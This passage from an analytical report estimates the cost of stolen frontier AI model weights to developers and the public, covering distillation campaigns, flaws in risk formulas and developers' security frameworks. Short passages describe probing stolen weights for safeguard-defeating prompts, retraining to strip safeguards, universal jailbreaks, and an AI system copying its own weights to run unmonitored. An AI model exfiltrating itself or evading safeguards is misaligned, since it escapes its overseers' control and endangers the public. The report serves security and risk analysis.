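| Selling the file to a state | A buyer who trusts the thief | A free model of equal quality |
| Intelligence and military work | A closed data centre and skilled engineers | A better model of the state's own |
| Speeding up AI research | Researchers and a great deal of computing power | Rivals' access to an equally good model |
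| Finding the model's weaknesses | A small expert team and modest computing power | The developer retiring the model |
| Use without safeguards | Some retraining | An open-weight model of equal ability |

Banerjee argues that even a state such as Russia couldn't compete with OpenAI on price if it sold access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. Suppose the developer charges $5 per million tokens and a thief with smaller data centres has costs of $4. Its service might vanish at any time, so the thief charges $4.50 to attract customers. Selling a trillion tokens a month would bring a profit of $500,000 a month, or $2 million over a four-month lead, while an OC4 operation can cost up to $10 million. The developer, with costs of perhaps $2, could also cut its price to $4, which would eliminate the thief's profit.

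A public service would expose the theft as well. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a secret passphrase into its model, type it into a suspicious service, and see whether the model reacts. (This is a backdoor of the kind described earlier, put to good use.)

The argument is weaker where the developer refuses to sell. American companies restrict access from some countries, and a grey market of resellers gets around these restrictions, so a thief could serve customers there without competing directly with the developer. But the thief would still have to compete with the resellers, who don't need data centres or stolen weights.

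States have better reasons than profit to steal weights. An intelligence agency that used an American company's model through the normal service would reveal its questions to that company. With a stolen copy, it could process secret material in a closed data centre. At the running cost RAND gave in 2024, reading a trillion tokens of intercepted messages would cost less than $5 million. The agency would need chips and engineers who can run the model without the developer's help, which a major state probably has or can get.

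Finding weaknesses in the model requires less equipment. Someone with the weights can calculate how each change in a prompt affects the answer, and can try millions of prompts without the developer seeing any of them. Prompts that defeat the safeguards may also work on the developer's service. This advantage lasts as long as people rely on the developer's model, even after free models catch up, and is greatest if those people include a rival government or its army.

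A thief can also remove the safeguards altogether by retraining the model, which Banerjee links to uses such as mass surveillance and weapons development. The value of doing so depends on how much more capable the stolen model is than open-weight models, whose safeguards are just as easy to remove.

Banerjee sees more value in stealing a model that its developer has not yet released, especially one that speeds up AI research. In his hypothetical example, a state that ran a model that makes research five times faster could do 20 months of work in four months, provided it had enough computing power for the extra experiments. Stealing a model before release also gives the thief a longer lead over free models. If free models catch up four months after release, a thief who stole the model two months before release has a six-month lead.

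Some thieves would have other motives. Activists might publish the weights because they believe AI should be open, though Banerjee thinks a state would not publish them, to avoid diplomatic damage. An AI system that copied its own weights might do so to run unmonitored.

### Distillation as a substitute for theft

A company that wants a competitive product can often get much of what it needs through distillation. In 2026, American developers and officials accused Chinese companies, in increasing detail, of doing this on a large scale.

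Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of "industrial-scale distillation attacks on our models", according to a Financial Times report cited in PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. Then, on 23 April, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo with similar accusations, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to gain access to Claude (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*).

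The fullest official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the 8 September advisory from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was likely aware of it. The agencies consider distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and say it has made development much faster and cheaper.

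The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions between teams of developers, sent requests through resellers known as transfer stations, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. By mid-2026, according to Help Net Security, Z.AI had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' step-by-step reasoning.

A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy called the accusations a "deliberate attack" on China's AI industry. The accusers have an interest in the matter, since the developers compete with these companies and the agencies serve a government trying to keep its lead. Still, the advisory is more than a general complaint, because it specifies which companies used which models.

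If the volumes are right, distillation is cheap. At a hypothetical price of $20 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens would cost $200,000, one-fiftieth of the upper budget for an OC4 operation. Distillation also carries little risk of prison, and the company can openly sell the resulting model and continue to develop it.

Distillation may lower the incentive to steal weights, depending on how much a theft would add for somebody who can already distill. The table uses invented values to compare a company and an intelligence service, each of which would spend $10 million on an operation with a 25% chance of success.

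| | Company | Intelligence service |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the stolen weights | $100 million | $500 million |
| Part of that value available through distillation | $80 million | $50 million |
| Value that theft would add | $20 million | $450 million |
| Expected gain from attempting theft, without distillation | $15 million | $115 million |
| Expected gain from attempting theft, with distillation | −$5 million | $102.5 million |

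Distillation turns theft from a good investment into a bad one for the company. It makes little difference to the intelligence service, because a distilled model has different weights and the service couldn't use it to study the original's weaknesses in detail. The service also couldn't distill a model that the developer has not released. The argument is therefore plausible for commercial rivals but weak for states, which are the more capable thieves. The known distillation campaigns also don't show that anyone has chosen distillation over theft, since one organisation can do both and theft would be much harder to detect.

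Distillation may also reduce the value of stolen weights indirectly. If it helps companies release good open-weight models sooner, both the owner and any thief have less time to profit from the frontier model's lead.

To make distillation less rewarding, the agencies recommend that developers watch for accounts that run around the clock without normal human pauses, vary the answers they give to suspects, and send suspects to weaker models without telling them. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the American government's plans will frighten Chinese laboratories. If the countermeasures did work, some of the incentive to steal weights would return. Suppose the company in the table could get only $20 million through distillation instead of $80 million. A theft would then add $80 million, and the expected gain from attempting one would rise from −$5 million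 to $10 million.

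## Harm to the public, and where multiplying goes wrong

The developer's lost sales and the thief's gain both leave out the harm to everybody else. An estimate of the total loss has to include that harm, but most of the expected harm may come from very unlikely outcomes. The model's abilities affect both the chance of a theft and the harm it does, so multiplying an average probability by an average loss can give the wrong answer.

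### From a stolen copy to public harm

Besides removing a model's safeguards, a thief can secretly give it new harmful abilities. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes this danger for open-weight models, but a thief can modify stolen weights just as freely.

Cyberattacks are the easiest path to quantify. Suppose a criminal group makes 100 attacks a year, 10% succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage, for $10 million in total. With the best open-weight model, it makes 250 attacks and 18% succeed, which does $45 million of damage. With a stolen frontier model, it makes 300 attacks and 20% succeed, which does $60 million. The theft therefore adds only $15 million a year to the damage the group could do with the open-weight model, or $5 million in total if open-weight models catch up after four months. But if the thief sells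 copies to 200 such groups, the added damage over those four months is $1 billion.

Theft can also take away defenders' head start. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release because of the model's hacking abilities. A developer that withholds a model can let trusted defenders use it first to find and fix flaws. A thief who copies the model before the defenders finish can exploit the flaws that remain. Zhang notes that early polling of experts suggests AI may favour attackers in the short term.

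Biological misuse is probably much less likely than cybercrime, but could be far worse. According to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Making such a weapon also takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so a stolen model would most help a group that already has these but lacks knowledge.

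If a rival state steals the model, the developer's country may lose some of its lead in AI. An American official might count the whole shift in power as harm, while someone in a neutral country might count only the added risk of an arms race or a war. The size of the shift depends on whether the thief has enough computing power to use the model widely.

Stolen weights may spread beyond the first thief, and the original developer can do little to stop this. If each holder has an independent 10% chance per year of losing control of its copy, the chance of at least one further leak within a year rises from 10% with one holder to 41% with five.

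Zhang proposes describing possible misusers by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money, and how long they are prepared to work. The harm from the same model weights can vary greatly with these attributes and with what the holder wants.

| Who holds the copy | Main danger to the public | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | More extortion and fraud | Computing power, police, better defences |
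| Intelligence service | Espionage, sabotage, military advantage | Fear of retaliation and of exposing the theft |
| Terrorist group | A small chance of mass casualties | Materials and laboratory skill |
| Activist who publishes the weights | All of the above | Only the limits on each new holder |
| AI system that copied itself | Depends on what it tries to do | Access to computers that can run it |

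Free models of similar ability limit both the thief's gain and the harm from a theft. Zhang uses the term "marginal risk" for the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do without it. In August 2025, OpenAI found that its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below its frontier closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Someone who stole the closed model that month for this knowledge would have gained very little over downloading gpt-oss-120b for free.

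Marginal risk can change quickly, and the baseline is often hard to agree on. The cybercrime example used Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models lag the frontier by about four months. Zhang cites an older estimate of six months to a year. With a one-year lag, the same 200 groups with the same model would cause $3 billion in harm instead of $1 billion.

### Harm outside the developer's accounts

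A developer that considers only its own losses will spend too little on security. Suppose a security measure costs $500 million a year and lowers the expected number of thefts from 0.2 to 0.1 a year. If each theft costs the developer $2 billion, the measure saves it $200 million a year, less than it costs. If each theft also costs other people $8 billion, the measure saves $1 billion a year in total, twice what it costs. Economists call the $8 billion an externality, because it falls on people who had no part in the developer's decision.

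The same gap exists in other industries. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey assesses the physical damage that a terrorist attack could do to its facilities, but does not model wider effects such as social disruption. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) says this may be a good analysis for the authority's managers but is inadequate for judging the real risk of an attack. Similarly, a developer's internal estimate of the loss from theft could be sound for its own managers but inadequate for judging the risk to the public.

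Developers also depend on one another's security. If five developers have similar models and each faces an average of 0.2 thefts a year, the chance that at least one has its weights stolen in a year is 63%. If one of them makes theft impossible, the chance falls only to 55%. That developer pays the full cost of its security, while the public remains exposed to thefts from the other four. The National Research Council cites work by Heal and Kunreuther showing that firms have little incentive to invest in security unless the rest of their sector does so at the same time.

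Making developers pay for the harm would help, but government insurance could undo some of the benefit. Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that a US law covering infrastructure owners' losses from terrorism gave the owners less reason to make their systems resilient, and may have made attacks more likely. A government that promised to cover the damage from stolen models would probably have to attach security conditions to avoid the same problem.

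### One theft in a thousand

In the table, invented figures show how the mean loss can depend almost entirely on a very unlikely outcome.

| Loss from one theft | Probability | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 99% | $1.98 billion |
| $100 billion | 0.9% | $0.90 billion |
| $10 trillion | 0.1% | $10.00 billion |
| Mean loss | | $12.88 billion |

An outcome that follows only one theft in a thousand accounts for 78% of the mean loss. In 99% of thefts, the loss is less than a sixth of the mean, so the mean does not describe a typical theft. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed.

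The mean is also very sensitive to the assumed 0.1% chance that a theft causes a catastrophe. If the true figure is 0.01%, the mean falls to about $3.9 billion, and if it is 0.5%, the mean rises to about $53 billion. An assessor could not determine the right figure from experience, because by the rule of three it would take about 3,000 thefts without a catastrophe to put a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on that chance.

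Tests of the model could justify raising the 0.1%, but not lowering it by much. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing kinds of tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe."

Simulation can hide the problem. If an assessor simulates 1,000 thefts, there is a 37% chance that none of them is a catastrophe, in which case the mean is about $2.9 billion. Running more simulations removes this error but doesn't make the assessor's 0.1% probability of catastrophe any more accurate.

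Value at risk leaves out the catastrophe. With 0.2 thefts a year, the 95th percentile of annual losses is $2 billion, and it would still be $2 billion if the worst outcome cost $100 trillion. A developer that set its reserves by this measure could cover an ordinary theft but would go bankrupt after a worse one.

Bankruptcy limits a developer's liability to what the company is worth. If the developer is worth $500 billion and is liable for all the harm, its expected loss from a theft is $1.98 billion + $0.90 billion + $0.50 billion, or about $3.4 billion. The public bears the other $9.5 billion of the mean.

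The $10 trillion figure is questionable because it may combine deaths, damaged infrastructure and a change in the balance of power. The National Research Council warned the Department of Homeland Security against adding up very different risks in a common unit, which it considered impractical and likely to mislead. Reporting the three rows separately lets readers see how much of the answer depends on the last row.

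### When probability and loss rise together

Even if every loss is modest, an assessor who is unsure of both the probability of theft and the loss can make a more basic error by averaging each one and multiplying the averages. This gives the right expected loss only if the probability and the loss are uncorrelated.

Let P be the annual probability of a theft, counting at most one theft a year, and L the loss if it happens. Both are uncertain. Write each as its average plus a deviation from that average:

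P = E[P] + p

L = E[L] + l

Here E[ ] means the average over all the possibilities, so p and l each average zero. Multiplying the two lines gives

PL = E[P]E[L] + E[P]l + E[L]p + pl

After averaging, the two middle terms disappear, because each is a fixed number multiplied by a deviation that averages zero. The average of pl is by definition the covariance of P and L, which leaves

E[PL] = E[P]E[L] + Cov(P, L)

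Suppose there are two equally likely cases. In one, the probability of theft is 1% and the loss is $1 billion. In the other, the probability is 10% and the loss is $100 billion. The averages are 5.5% and $50.5 billion, and their product is about $2.8 billion.

The correct method is to multiply probability by loss in each case and then average the results. The first case contributes half of 1% × $1 billion, or $0.005 billion, and the second contributes half of 10% × $100 billion, or $5 billion, so the expected annual loss is about $5.0 billion. This exceeds the product of the averages by the covariance. In each case the probability is 4.5 percentage points from its average and the loss is $49.5 billion from its average, with both above or both below, so the covariance is 0.045 × $49.5 billion, or about $2.2 billion.

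A model's capability is a likely cause of such a correlation. A more capable model attracts more attempts because it is worth more to a thief, and it can do more harm once stolen. The type of attacker can have the same effect, since a state is more likely than an amateur to succeed and is better equipped to use the model afterwards.

The correlation can also be negative if a developer protects its most dangerous models much better, and multiplying the averages then overstates the expected loss instead of understating it. For example, two equally likely cases might be a 10% annual probability with a $1 billion loss and a 1% annual probability with a $100 billion loss. The expected annual loss would be $0.55 billion, and the product of the averages would be about five times too high.

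Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticised formulas then used for American infrastructure, partly because they ignored such correlations. Threat, vulnerability and consequence correspond to attempt frequency, success probability and loss. Cox also objected that the terms were subjective and ambiguous, that analysts could not properly add up the resulting risks, and that the scores did not show how best to divide a security budget.

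An assessor can account for the correlation by multiplying the terms within each case before averaging, for example for each model and class of attacker. The National Research Council agrees that such conditional estimates can capture the links between the terms and that analysts can still multiply them. It adds that multiplication can't represent feedback, in which a choice that changes one term leads people to change the others.

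### Attackers who respond to the defence

The formula works fairly well for floods. According to the National Research Council, engineers may first have used it in the nineteenth century to forecast flood risk on the Thames, and the Department of Homeland Security's models for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes were close to the state of the art in 2010. But the council concluded that it was "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. Unlike a flood, a terrorist can respond to defences by choosing a weaker target, and so can somebody who wants a model's weights.

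The objection applies to probabilistic risk assessment in general, the family of methods that engineers developed for reactors and other complex systems. In 1976 Rasmussen warned, in a passage the council quotes, that these methods treat failures as basically random, and that deliberate human actions are not random.

Brown and Cox show that an estimate can become wrong because the attacker learns of it. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker sees the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, avoids the bottom two because they may be too hard, and chooses the one in the middle. The attacks that the experts ranked highest then have no chance of happening. A different attacker, unsure what would work, might choose the attack that the experts think most likely to succeed. He would then carry out whichever attack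 they ranked first, so a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

A developer can keep its ranking secret, but an attacker may still be able to observe the defences and can choose when to act. As an invented example, suppose a thief's chance of success each month is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 20%, as software and staff change. A thief who attacks every month makes 12 attempts a year with an average chance of 10%, which gives 1.2 expected thefts. A thief who waits for a chance of at least 15% makes about 3 attempts a year with an average chance of 17.5%, which gives about 0.5 expected thefts.

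If the developer saw attempts fall from 12 to 3 and still assumed a 10% chance of success for each attempt, it would expect 0.3 thefts, which is more than 40% too low. Attempt frequency and success probability are separate factors in the FAIR model, but the thief's patience affects both.

Brown and Cox's main example is about what attackers can find out. An attacker can use plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Without a defence, either plan would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts each to 200,000.

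If the attacker can discover in advance whether plan B would work, protecting lightly against both plans saves 576,000 lives on average, while protecting only against plan B saves 540,000. There is a 60% chance that plan B would work, in which case he uses it. Otherwise he falls back on plan A, which has a 30% chance of success. A conventional analysis would recommend protecting only against plan B, because it predicts that the attacker will choose that plan. The table gives the expected deaths under each defence, calculated from Brown and Cox's figures.

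| What the attacker can find out first | Expected deaths, heavy defence against B only | Expected deaths, light defence against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

(The last row assumes that the attacker chooses A if both would work.) Protecting heavily against plan A alone is worse than either option in every row, with at least 450,000 expected deaths. A defender who does not know which row applies can choose the defence with the smallest worst case, which is the light defence against both plans. Brown and Cox recommend this approach, called robust optimisation, when the defender can only narrow the attacker's probabilities to a set of possibilities. *Nature plays with dice* reaches a similar result for dividing a budget between sites. It is best to concentrate the money on the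 sites where it does most good when the threat is chance, but to spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites when the opponent is strategic.

A thief might target a developer by recruiting an employee or by breaking in through the network. A thief who has already tested a flaw on a copy of the developer's software knows much more about the network route than the developer does. That would be a reason to keep some protection against insiders even if every estimate were that thieves would come through the network.

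### What past success rates can hide

Even a good record of attacks can mislead the defender if attackers differ in ways the defender can't see. Brown and Cox illustrate this with an invented record of two types of attack by elite and ordinary attackers.

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
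| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Both kinds of attacker succeed more often with attack B, but attack A has the higher overall success rate because elite attackers mostly used it. A defender who has only the first row would conclude that A is four times as likely to succeed and would spend the money on stopping it. If new defences pushed everyone towards B, the success rate within each group would roughly double.

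A developer's records could mislead in the same way if states usually tried one route and criminals another. Sorting attempts by RAND's attacker classes would help if the developer could tell who was behind each attempt. The records would still omit some of what an attacker knows about his own skills and plans.

In their work on counterterrorism, Rios and Rios Insua describe a dispute centred on rankings of this kind. Ezell and colleagues defended conventional tools such as event trees. They argued that all probabilities, whether about terrorists or engineered systems, depend on the assessor's current knowledge, and they called expected consequences a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. In reply to Brown and Cox, Ezell said that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not show that the proposed alternatives would work at full scale.

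Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts can't account for knowledge that only the terrorists have. They also correctly pointed out that one small counterexample disproves a general claim, so the formula does not always rank defences properly. The counterexample does not show how often the formula gets the ranking wrong in practice, and nobody could measure that for the theft of weights.

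### Modelling the thief's decision

An assessor can model the attacker's choice of whether to attack instead of assigning a fixed number to attempt frequency. In the simplest version, the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and chooses the defence that leaves the smallest loss. Cox recommends two-level models of this kind, and the National Research Council advised the Department of Homeland Security to explore game theory and models of attackers and defenders.

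Game theory often assumes that each side knows the other's goals and probability estimates, which is unrealistic for a developer and a foreign intelligence service. Adversarial risk analysis relaxes this assumption. As *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) explains, the analyst considers the problem from the opponent's side and assigns probability distributions to whatever is unknown, such as the opponent's goals, resources and beliefs.

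Adversarial risk analysis can also require fewer estimates than Bayesian game theory. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) calculates that a basic game with n players who act simultaneously requires n − 1 probability distributions under adversarial risk analysis and n × (n − 1) under Bayesian game theory. For one developer and five possible thieves, that is 5 distributions instead of 30.

The probability of an attack then depends on the defences. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) writes it as p(t | e), the probability of cyberattack t if the defender has adopted the set of controls e. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) makes the same correction to the basic risk formula for any opponent who can observe the defender's actions.

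In this example with invented figures, a group would have to spend $10 million on an operation targeting a developer's model weights. The developer thinks the weights are equally likely to be worth $50 million, $200 million or $1 billion to the group. The group attacks only if its chance of success multiplied by that value exceeds the cost.

| Chance of success against the defences | Chance that the group attacks | Chance of theft | Chance of theft if the group always attacked |
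|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| 10% | 67% | 6.7% | 10% |
| 4% | 33% | 1.3% | 4% |

At a 10% chance of success, an operation to obtain weights worth $50 million has an expected return of only $5 million, so the group would not attempt it. Better defences reduce both the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds. An assessor who held the number of attempts fixed would therefore underestimate the benefit of better defences, and the error would grow as defences improved. The group that values the weights at $1 billion attacks in every row, so deterrence is weakest against the groups that value the weights most.

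The example assumes that the group knows its true chance of success. If it always believes the chance is 25%, it attacks no matter what the developer does, and the last column applies. The analyst can add a probability distribution for the group's beliefs, but she has little evidence for that either. Adversarial risk analysis makes the attacker's reasoning explicit but doesn't supply the missing facts, and Brown and Cox's point about what only the attacker knows also applies to it.

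A group that gives up on one developer may also turn to another with a similar model. This lowers the first developer's risk but makes the public no safer. An assessor working for a government should therefore model how the group chooses between developers, though a single developer has little reason to.

### Colours, scores and false precision

Many organisations avoid these difficulties by rating likelihood and impact in a risk matrix. According to the blog Eight to Late (2009), Cox proved that such a matrix can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one. The errors get worse if likely risks tend to have small impacts and unlikely risks tend to have large ones, and using the matrix can then be worse than ranking the risks at random.

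The invented matrix below has two bands for probability, divided at 50%, and two for harm, divided at $50 billion. A risk is "low" if both terms are in the lower band and "medium" if one is in the upper band.

| Risk | Probability | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $35 billion | Low | $14 billion |
| B | 10% | $65 billion | Medium | $6.5 billion |
| C | 65% | $10 billion | Medium | $6.5 billion |

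The risk with the lowest rating has more than twice the expected loss of the others. More bands would make such mistakes smaller but would not remove them. A developer's security risks probably follow the pattern that suits a matrix least, ranging from frequent phishing that does little damage to the theft of a frontier model. The top band for loss also has no upper limit, so a $100 billion loss and a $10 trillion loss can fall in the same square.

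Numerical scores can be equally misleading. The National Research Council describes a demonstration in which imagined improvements raised an index of a region's security from 52.48 to 68.78. The Department of Homeland Security's analysts presented this as a "31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability", but the council could not tell what had fallen by 31%. It also pointed out that if the scores were accurate only to within 20%, the first could be 63 and the second 55, which would mean the index had fallen.

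A formula can also hide the fact that one term determines almost all of the result. For its homeland security grants, the US emergency agency FEMA set vulnerability to 1 for every applicant and, in most programmes, gave threat a weight of 20% and consequences 80%. Population dominated the consequences term, so the council concluded that FEMA was roughly using population as a substitute for risk, and recommended that it say so openly. Similarly, if an assessor of weight theft has no information about defences and assumes that an attack is equally likely to succeed against every developer, her ranking will reflect little more than how valuable and dangerous their models are.

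### When a comparison survives

The National Research Council still advised the department to keep threat, vulnerability and consequences as a framework. Breaking a risk into parts makes people state what they assume about each one. If one assessor puts the annual probability of theft at 5% and another at 40%, they can find out whether they disagree about attempts, defences or the attacker's response. Two assessors who both write "medium" may never notice that they disagree. Breaking the risk into parts is particularly useful for frontier AI, where the technology changes too fast for a stable scientific consensus to form (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026).

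Numerical estimates are still worth making when their ranges are wide. The council notes that estimates in mature fields are often uncertain by a factor of 3 to 10 or more. However, flood engineers can check their models against long records, which do not exist for theft of weights.

The council was more optimistic about comparing ways to reduce risk than about combining every risk into one total. A comparison can still be valid when the absolute estimate is far off, if the error affects both options equally. Suppose one safeguard cuts the chance that an attempt succeeds from 10% to 6%, and another with the same cost cuts it from 10% to 8%. The first reduces the expected loss by 40% and the second by 20%. The number of attempts and the cost of a theft cancel out, so these percentages are the same whether there are two attempts a year or twenty, and whether a theft costs $2 billion or $2 trillion.

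Attempt frequency and loss per theft cancel out of a comparison between two safeguards only if both safeguards leave them unchanged or change them in the same proportion. This condition may not hold if the safeguards stop different attackers. Suppose criminals steal weights at a rate of 0.02 a year and states at a rate of 0.18. One safeguard halves the criminal rate, which prevents 0.01 thefts a year. The other cuts the state rate by a quarter, which prevents 0.045. The first is better only if a criminal theft does more than 4.5 times as much harm as a state theft. The assessor therefore has to judge that ratio, though not the absolute harm, and consider whether the thieves would switch to another route.

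Deciding whether to buy a safeguard at all requires an absolute estimate, though sometimes a rough one is enough. If a measure costs $100 million a year and prevents 0.05 thefts a year, it pays for itself once the average theft costs more than $2 billion. In the heavy-tailed example, the average is above $2 billion even if the catastrophe is ten times less likely than assumed. If the measure costs $1 billion a year, the average theft has to cost more than $20 billion. The measure is then worth buying if five thefts in a thousand lead to a $10 trillion loss, but not if only one does, and the available evidence can't distinguish between those rates.

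## How developers and regulators set security requirements

AI developers mostly avoid estimating the probability of theft. They test what a model can do, and if its dangerous abilities reach a set threshold, they give its weights a level of protection that they chose in advance. This step doesn't require an estimate of how often attackers will try or succeed, although whoever chose the level must have had some view of both. European regulators want estimates of likelihood, but they accept very rough ones.

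### What triggers stronger protection

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, pairs each capability threshold with the measures Anthropic plans to take and those it recommends to the whole industry. A model reaches one threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic protects such models with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a package of protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The package had more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

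Two higher thresholds cover models that could replace the few specialists able to design a new weapon of this kind, and models that automate AI research. Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should protect the weights of both kinds of model from theft and alteration, with security roughly at RAND's SL4. For models that automate AI research, it thinks the defences should also hold against malicious insiders, including the chief executive.

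Anthropic does not promise to reach SL4 itself. At the higher weapons threshold, it commits only to protections at least as strong as ASL-3. At the AI research threshold, it commits to ambitious security research and to logging all critical AI development. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. It promises to delay its most capable models until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, but only while it has clear evidence of a significant lead.

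OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development as well. According to ailabwatch's review of the April 2025 version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, High capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement triggers security controls, but OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capability. ailabwatch also wanted OpenAI to name the attackers it planned to withstand. OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

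Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) uses RAND's security levels. It recommends SL2 for models that give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) restricts access to a model that would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophe on its list, and requires protection against hacking and exfiltration. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) sets a single goal, to keep a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models.

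| Developer | What triggers stronger protection | Attackers the defences should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with chemical or biological weapons; automated AI research | Criminals, hacktivists and industrial spies under ASL-3; most OC4 operations under the industry-wide SL4 recommendation |
| OpenAI | High ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | Not named in the 2025 version |
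| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels | Those that match the RAND level, from OC2 up to OC4 |
| Meta | Significant help with a listed catastrophe | Not named |
| xAI | None, since one goal applies throughout | Motivated non-state actors |

None of the five frameworks appears to state a probability of theft, either as an estimate or as a limit. Anthropic defines its AI research threshold partly in numbers, as AI progressing as much in one year as it otherwise would in two, but has no comparable number for how unlikely theft must be.

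### Risk reports without a theft probability

Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic (2026) described these reports as quantifying risk when it announced them, but their main results are in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible" and the risk from new chemical and biological weapons low "with substantial uncertainty". Its summary of findings does not rate the risk of theft and mentions theft only as one of the dangers that ASL-3 guards against.

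According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August report's appendix on weight security puts the insiders and state hackers mentioned earlier outside the scope of ASL-3 and lists ten controls. These include limits on outbound bandwidth, two-person approval for access to weights, and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. Anthropic redacted caveats about six of the ten controls without identifying which six. Readers therefore know that most of the controls have some weakness, but not whether the weaknesses all lie on the same route to the weights. The rud.is account includes no probability of theft.

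Anthropic expects securing model weights to get harder because new data centres add places to attack, attackers gain from AI faster than defenders do, and closing other ways of getting at a model's abilities makes stealing the weights more attractive. The last reason matches the earlier argument about distillation. Each of the three would make attacks more frequent or more likely to succeed, even if the model itself stayed the same.

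Anthropic divided the risk from misaligned models into the probability of an event, the expected harm if it happens, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi accepts that this formula is true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its parts. A similar formula for weight theft would have the same problem.

A verbal rating can change without anyone knowing by how much. Anthropic raised the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August, Axios reported, although the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Anthropic also corrected an old rating because the February report did not account for an eleven-month period when filters against biological misuse were off for contractors who rate the models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon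 filters off* quotes Anthropic as concluding that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

An estimate of the probability of theft should allow for the possibility that a security control is switched off without anyone knowing. Suppose an assessor thinks a criminal group has a 2% chance of success if a developer's defences work as described, and a 30% chance if an important control is off. If the assessor sees a 10% chance that the control is off, the group's overall chance of success is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%, more than twice the 2% estimate.

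### The likelihood judgement inside a security level

In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 to protect against sophisticated insiders, and it explained its reasoning about likelihood unusually clearly. The weapons threat it was worried about involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It judged that a universal jailbreak, a method of prompting that reliably defeats the safeguards, was more likely than theft to cause this, and that the few employees who might be able to steal the weights did not significantly affect the risk.

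Suppose, using invented numbers, that the annual chance of a widely used universal jailbreak is 20% and the chance of theft by an insider is 1%. The chance of at least one is 20.8%, so ignoring insiders makes little difference. If better filters reduce the jailbreak chance to 2%, the total falls to about 3%, and insiders account for a third of it. Ignoring insiders can therefore become a mistake because a different safeguard has improved.

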